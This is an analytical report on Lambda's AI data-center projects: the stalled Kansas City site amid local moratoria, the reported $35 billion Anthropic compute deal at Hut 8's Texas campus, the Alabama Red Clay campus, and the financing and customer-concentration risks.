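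Emails released under the state's public records law and cited by Ledonne also show that Lambda planned to arrange more natural gas for the site with Spire, the local gas company. Lambda may have wanted gas generators to cover the gap, though the purpose isn't in the emails as reported. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources issues air permits for data centers that generate their own electricity.

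### The change of policy in Kansas City

Opposition to data centers in the region grew over the following months. On June 22, Jackson County stopped processing data-center applications for 180 days (Kaut, 2026, *Jackson County Legislature approves 180-day moratorium on processing data center land use*). Independence, a city east of Kansas City, adopted a similar pause, and its voters removed three of the five council members who had approved tax breaks for a Nebius data center. Neither pause applies to Lambda's building, which is in Platte County.

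Residents suspected that a 20-story data center proposed for downtown Kansas City was a scheme to win tax incentives, according to *Kansas City residents question whether a 20-story data center is a developer's* (Flores, 2026). The developer first proposed to replace a historic building, then worked with a preservation group to protect it. The city received 475 letters against the tower and none in favor, and the council unanimously rejected the proposal in November.

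Port KC also changed its position. Stephens told Higginbotham in November that the agency was not "currently considering any data center projects" and favored "a measured approach". Mayor Quinton Lucas, who had praised Lambda's plan a year earlier for bringing "an empty asset back to life", now wanted to pause all new large data centers. A local group, KC Data Center Watchdog, called for a permanent ban. The building trades council opposed any moratorium because it would mean fewer apprenticeships, and Evergy's chief customer officer, Chuck Caisley, preferred asking developers for benefits such as school funding. Evergy still had more than 200 applications for power from data centers across Kansas and Missouri.

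This matters more for Lambda's later phases than for the first 24 MW. Since January 2026, large data centers in Kansas City have needed the council's approval, which could affect an expansion even if the existing building is exempt. A site above 75 MW would also fall under a special electricity rate, up to 20% higher than Evergy's existing rate for large customers (Evergy, 2025). Higginbotham adds that the rules require a commitment of at least 12 years and payment for at least 80% of the reserved power. For a 100 MW site, Lambda would have to pay for at least 80 MW every month, used or not, for far longer than the four or five years of a typical GPU contract.

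### Whether the site has opened

As of early December 2026, no source reports that the Kansas City site has opened, and none reports that Lambda has cancelled it.

The best evidence that the site opened is from March 2026, when Lambda (2026) described an AI factory with more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs and wrote that its new optical network was "running in production". The number matches the Kansas City plan, but Lambda did not name the site, and the cluster would have been running more than two months before the date set for Kansas City's electricity. The cluster was probably somewhere else, unless the old building had enough power for an earlier start.

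In June, Evergy spoke of meeting "the customer's power needs and timeline", which suggests that the project had not been abandoned. Data Center Map still listed the building as planned in August, although directories can be slow to update.

Lambda could also go ahead without the bonds. They would have lowered its taxes, but Lambda and its lenders would have had to fund the building and the chips either way. The state's sales tax exemption is a separate program, and nothing in the reports suggests that Lambda lost it. Without the property tax relief, the site would be less profitable, perhaps enough that Lambda would put the GPUs in another building. Stephens's November statement implies that Lambda had not reapplied by then.

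The early 2026 opening almost certainly slipped, since the power was not due until June. Beyond that, the 24 MW remains announced capacity.

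## The Texas and Alabama projects

Lambda's two largest projects date from the second half of 2026, and both are much larger than the 24 MW planned for Kansas City. In Nueces County, Texas, Lambda has reportedly agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from a site of about 350 MW that another company is building. In Lowndes County, Alabama, Lambda plans to develop a 1,000 MW campus itself but has not named a customer.

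### The Anthropic contract in Texas

On August 31, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would pay Lambda $35 billion for computing over six years. Reuters and the news agency AFP each found an unnamed source who confirmed the deal, though all three outlets may have spoken to the same person. Reuters' source put the capacity at about 350 MW, according to BIC Magazine's *Anthropic signs $35B AI cloud deal tied to Texas data center*, and none of the companies immediately commented.

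Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, is developing the campus, which it calls Beacon Point. Nvidia leases the space from Hut 8. Lambda pays Nvidia for access, installs chips it buys from Nvidia, and sells the computing to Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*). Nobody has disclosed what Lambda will pay Nvidia for the space.

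The Next Web (2026) instead reports that Lambda holds the lease and Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8. This is unlikely because Hut 8 calls its tenant a "high-investment-grade company", which fits Nvidia but not a neocloud that has only recently begun to raise large loans. The Financial Times had also named Nvidia as the tenant in July, citing five people, and wrote that Nvidia could sublet to neoclouds, according to Reuters' *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026). Lambda may therefore hold a sublease, much as it did under Supermicro in Vernon.

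Hut 8 (2026) describes two 15-year leases with a single unnamed tenant, each for 352 MW of "IT capacity", the power available to the computers themselves. Both are triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent. The rent rises by 3% a year. The tenant can extend each lease three times, by five years each time, which would raise the total rent from $19.6 billion to $50.2 billion.

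| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lease announced | May 6, 2026 | July 20, 2026 |
| IT capacity | 352 MW | 352 MW |
| Grid power | About 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Rent over 15 years | $9.8 billion | $9.8 billion |
| First data hall due | Third quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 |

The grid connection should start supplying power in the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic's 350 MW closely matches one phase, but The Energy Mag's *Anthropic's $35B Lambda Deal* notes that the reports do not establish which phase Anthropic will use, or whether it will later take space elsewhere on the campus. Lambda's first halls could therefore open in late 2027 or not until mid-2028.

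### What the contract is worth per megawatt

Spread evenly over six years, $35 billion is about $5.8 billion a year, or $16.7 million per megawatt per year. This assumes that Anthropic pays for all 350 MW from the first day and that the 350 MW is IT capacity. If the halls open in stages within the six years, the rate for the capacity in use would be higher. If the 350 MW were grid power, only about 246 MW would reach the computers at Beacon Point's ratio, and the price would be $23.7 million per megawatt per year. The 350 MW is probably not grid power, because it closely matches Hut 8's 352 MW.

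The price is plausible for GPU computing. In Nvidia's standard GB300 layout, 352 MW would support 150,000 to 165,000 GPUs. Anthropic would then pay about $4.04 to $4.44 per GPU per hour, somewhat more than the roughly $3.70 in Nvidia's reported contract for 10,000 GPUs. But by late 2027, Lambda may well be installing a newer generation of GPUs that cost more and use more power per chip.

Rent for the building would total $3.4 billion over the first six years, a tenth of what Anthropic is to pay. This estimate is based on one phase's average cost to Hut 8's tenant of about $1.9 million per megawatt per year, and assumes that rent starts at about $527 million a year and rises 3% annually. Nvidia may charge Lambda more than it pays Hut 8. The rest of Anthropic's money has to cover electricity, chips, interest and staff before Lambda makes a profit.

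The chips are the largest expense, and Lambda has to pay for them before Anthropic pays for using them. The Kansas City estimate left $37,000 per GPU for equipment. At that price, 150,000 GPUs would cost about $5.6 billion, one and a half times the debt Lambda added between May and October 2026. The actual cost is probably higher, because the Kansas City figure may not include all the servers.

Anthropic's six-year contract also ends nine years before the lease. On the same assumptions, about $6.4 billion of rent for the phase would still be due after the contract ends. The Energy Mag notes that the companies have not disclosed who bears this risk. If Lambda's agreement with Nvidia also lasts six years, Nvidia would bear it. If Lambda has taken the space for 15 years, it will need another customer and probably new chips.

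### The Red Clay campus in Alabama

Lambda announced its Alabama project, Red Clay, in early November 2026. In *Lambda announces $33.1 billion AI data center in Lowndes County*, Gallagher (2026) reports that the investment is estimated at $33.1 billion and that construction is due to begin in the first quarter of 2027 and take up to five years. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which prepares sites for data centers, had announced the project earlier and readied the land.

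Under earlier plans, the campus would have four data center buildings of about 720,000 square feet each, plus a warehouse and an office, on roughly 800 acres near Montgomery. ServerNews' *Lambda построит гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД в Алабаме* (2026), a Russian summary of a Datacenter Dynamics report, repeats these figures and gives a planned capacity of 1,000 MW, with room to grow to 1,500 MW. According to the summary, the first building is expected to open in the fourth quarter of 2028. Lambda was still working on the final design when it announced the project.

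Alabama Power would supply the electricity if regulators approve. Lambda has promised to cover the full cost of the new power and grid equipment through upfront commitments, so that the utility's other customers do not pay for it. This adds to the money Lambda needs before the campus earns anything.

The headline investment is about twice the minimum in the project's documents. According to ServerNews, documents that Cloverleaf published commit "the company", which could mean either Cloverleaf or Lambda, to "commercially reasonable" efforts to invest at least $16 billion within seven years of the facility entering service. Such a commitment generally requires a serious attempt, but lets the company stop if the investment no longer makes business sense.

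The two sums could both be accurate, since a company has good reason to set a legal minimum well below its plans. The $33.1 billion may also cover a longer period and include replacement servers, since the published tax forecasts run to 2049. If the seven years start when the first building opens, the $16 billion would be due by late 2035, more than three years after construction should end.

Costs in Texas suggest that even the lower sum includes some computers. Hut 8 (2026) raised $4.25 billion in bonds for Beacon Point's first phase, which has about 500 MW of grid power. At that rate, buildings for 1,000 MW would need about $8.5 billion of debt, plus the developer's own money. So much of the $33.1 billion is probably for GPUs, which Lambda would have little reason to buy before it had customers.

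### Taxes and local objections in Lowndes County

The county commission voted 3–2 to approve a 20-year tax abatement for the project, according to the headline of a Yellowhammer News report. An abatement reduces or cancels taxes the company would otherwise owe. Neither the value of this abatement nor the list of taxes it covers is public.

Even with the abatement, the county expects $2.8 billion in local tax revenue through 2049, Gallagher reports, of which more than $1.6 billion would go to the county's public schools. That is about $63,000 per student per year, which implies a district of only about 1,100 students. The schools' large share would make sense if the abatement doesn't cover school taxes.

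If these forecasts assume the full $33.1 billion and Lambda stops at $16 billion, the schools would receive much less than forecast. Lambda also expects more than 1,000 construction jobs and 225 permanent ones. Lambda and Cloverleaf are giving $10 million to a local foundation for community benefits.

Residents doubt that the benefits will outweigh the effects on the area's resources and character. Some have asked for more information about the environmental impact, financial arrangements and long-term costs. Opponents of the Kansas City bond request also complained of secrecy, and the Alabama project involves many more commitments to examine. After the commission voted on the tax relief, Lambda promised meetings with residents, a cooling system that reuses its water, and a program with the irrigation company N-Drip to return at least as much water as the campus uses.

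### Who builds, who owns and who has a customer

| | Beacon Point, Texas | Red Clay, Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda's role | Installs and runs chips in leased space | Develops the campus |
| Land and buildings | Hut 8 | Lambda to build; landowner not disclosed |
| Construction risk | Mainly Hut 8 and its bondholders | Mainly Lambda, unless a partner takes a share |
| Grid power | 1,000 MW under agreement with AEP Texas | 1,000 MW planned, subject to approval |
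| Customer | Anthropic, according to unnamed sources | None named |
| Status | Phase 1 under construction, Phase 2 site work under way in July | Announced; construction due to begin in early 2027 |

In Texas, Hut 8 has hired Jacobs, a construction management company, for the first phase under a multibillion-dollar agreement, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The share of any cost overrun that Jacobs would bear is not public. The project's bonds pay 6.129% interest and are due in 2042. They are secured by the project alone, so bondholders cannot pursue the parent company if the project fails.

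Delays at Beacon Point could still cost Lambda money, because it could owe payments on idle chips. Hut 8 also redesigned the first hall during development to fit 57% more IT capacity on the same land with the same grid supply. The redesign could benefit everyone involved, but it leaves less room for error in the cooling and electrical work.

The Alabama project is a much bigger change for Lambda, whose infrastructure head, Patchett, had argued about a year earlier against rushing to own data centers. Lambda would be responsible for four large buildings with no announced tenant. The five-year schedule reduces the risk somewhat, because Lambda could finish one building and wait for customers before starting the next. ServerNews also reports that Lambda announced plans in September for another data center, in Oklahoma.

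### Lambda's revenue and the new funding round

Lambda expects revenue of more than $1.5 billion in 2026, more than double the $700 million that Sacra's *Lambda Labs* estimates for 2025. Sacra advises caution because Lambda first expected close to $600 million in 2024, then told investors to expect about $400 million. Much of the forecast depends on when new clusters enter service.

Both projects are very large compared with Lambda's revenue. Anthropic's average payment of $5.8 billion a year would be almost four times Lambda's expected 2026 revenue. Spending $33.1 billion in Alabama over five years would average $6.6 billion a year, more than four times that revenue. Lambda would need outside financing for most of either project. Its lenders have so far relied on contracts with named customers, and Red Clay has no such contract.

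Lambda is also selling new shares. Dina reported that in August 2026 it was discussing a round of up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more. By early October the planned round had grown to as much as $4 billion, led by the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue, at a valuation of $14.5 billion before the new money. 东方财富网's *AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report citing people familiar with the matter, describes it as the last round before an initial public offering. Management is aiming to go public in 2027.

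If Lambda raised the full $4 billion, the new investors would own about 22% of a company worth $18.5 billion. The money would cover about an eighth of Red Clay's announced cost. If Lambda had to supply a fifth of that cost and borrow the rest, its share would be $6.6 billion. As of early December 2026, no source has reported that the round has closed.

### One customer, 70% of the backlog

Lambda's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled, rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September. The figures come from a letter to a fund's investors that the Wall Street Journal obtained. *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, summarizes the letter. The $35 billion increase equals the reported value of the Anthropic contract, which supports the unnamed sources' account of the price, although the letter may draw on the same information.

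It also means that Anthropic accounts for about 70% of the backlog. Without Anthropic, the total would have stayed at about $15 billion over the summer, with any other new contracts roughly replacing the work Lambda had delivered. The Microsoft and Nvidia contracts are reported to be worth only about $3.5 billion together, so most of the remaining $15 billion comes from contracts whose customers or sizes are not public. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had a backlog of $104 billion in August, which is about twice Lambda's.

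Lambda's value now depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to pay, a risk that 东方财富网 points out. Anthropic has made many other similar commitments. Kitson counts at least $135 billion in computing deals in 2026 alone, and a similar contract with Nscale is worth $45 billion over six years. If Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than planned, the company might try to renegotiate several of these deals at once. Lambda would be in a weak position because it would have billions of dollars of chips installed for one customer.

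Lenders may see it the same way. Both of Lambda's contract-backed loans relied on customers with investment-grade ratings, and the reports on the Texas deal mention neither a rating for Anthropic nor a guarantee from anyone else. At Hut 8's other campus, in Louisiana, Google guarantees the lease of Fluidstack, a cloud company that works with Anthropic. If Nvidia or another strong company gave Lambda's lenders similar support, borrowing for the chips would be much easier.

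The case for the contract is that GPUs are scarce, so Lambda could rent the chips to someone else if Anthropic stopped paying. CoreWeave's chief executive says that company's capacity is sold out. Six years is also long for a GPU contract, and probably long enough for Lambda to repay the cost of the chips while they are still in use. Dependence on one customer is not new for Lambda, since Nvidia was its largest customer in 2025. If Lambda had turned Anthropic down, its backlog would have been more varied but much smaller.

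That defense is convincing only while demand for AI computing exceeds supply. The most likely reason for Anthropic to stop paying is a general fall in that demand, which would also make it hard for Lambda to find another tenant for 350 MW at a similar price. Nvidia, reportedly Lambda's landlord in Texas, would have reasons to help, but other neoclouds would need its support too.

Beacon Point's first hall is due in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest, so Lambda could go public and sell shares to investors before Anthropic has used any of the capacity there.
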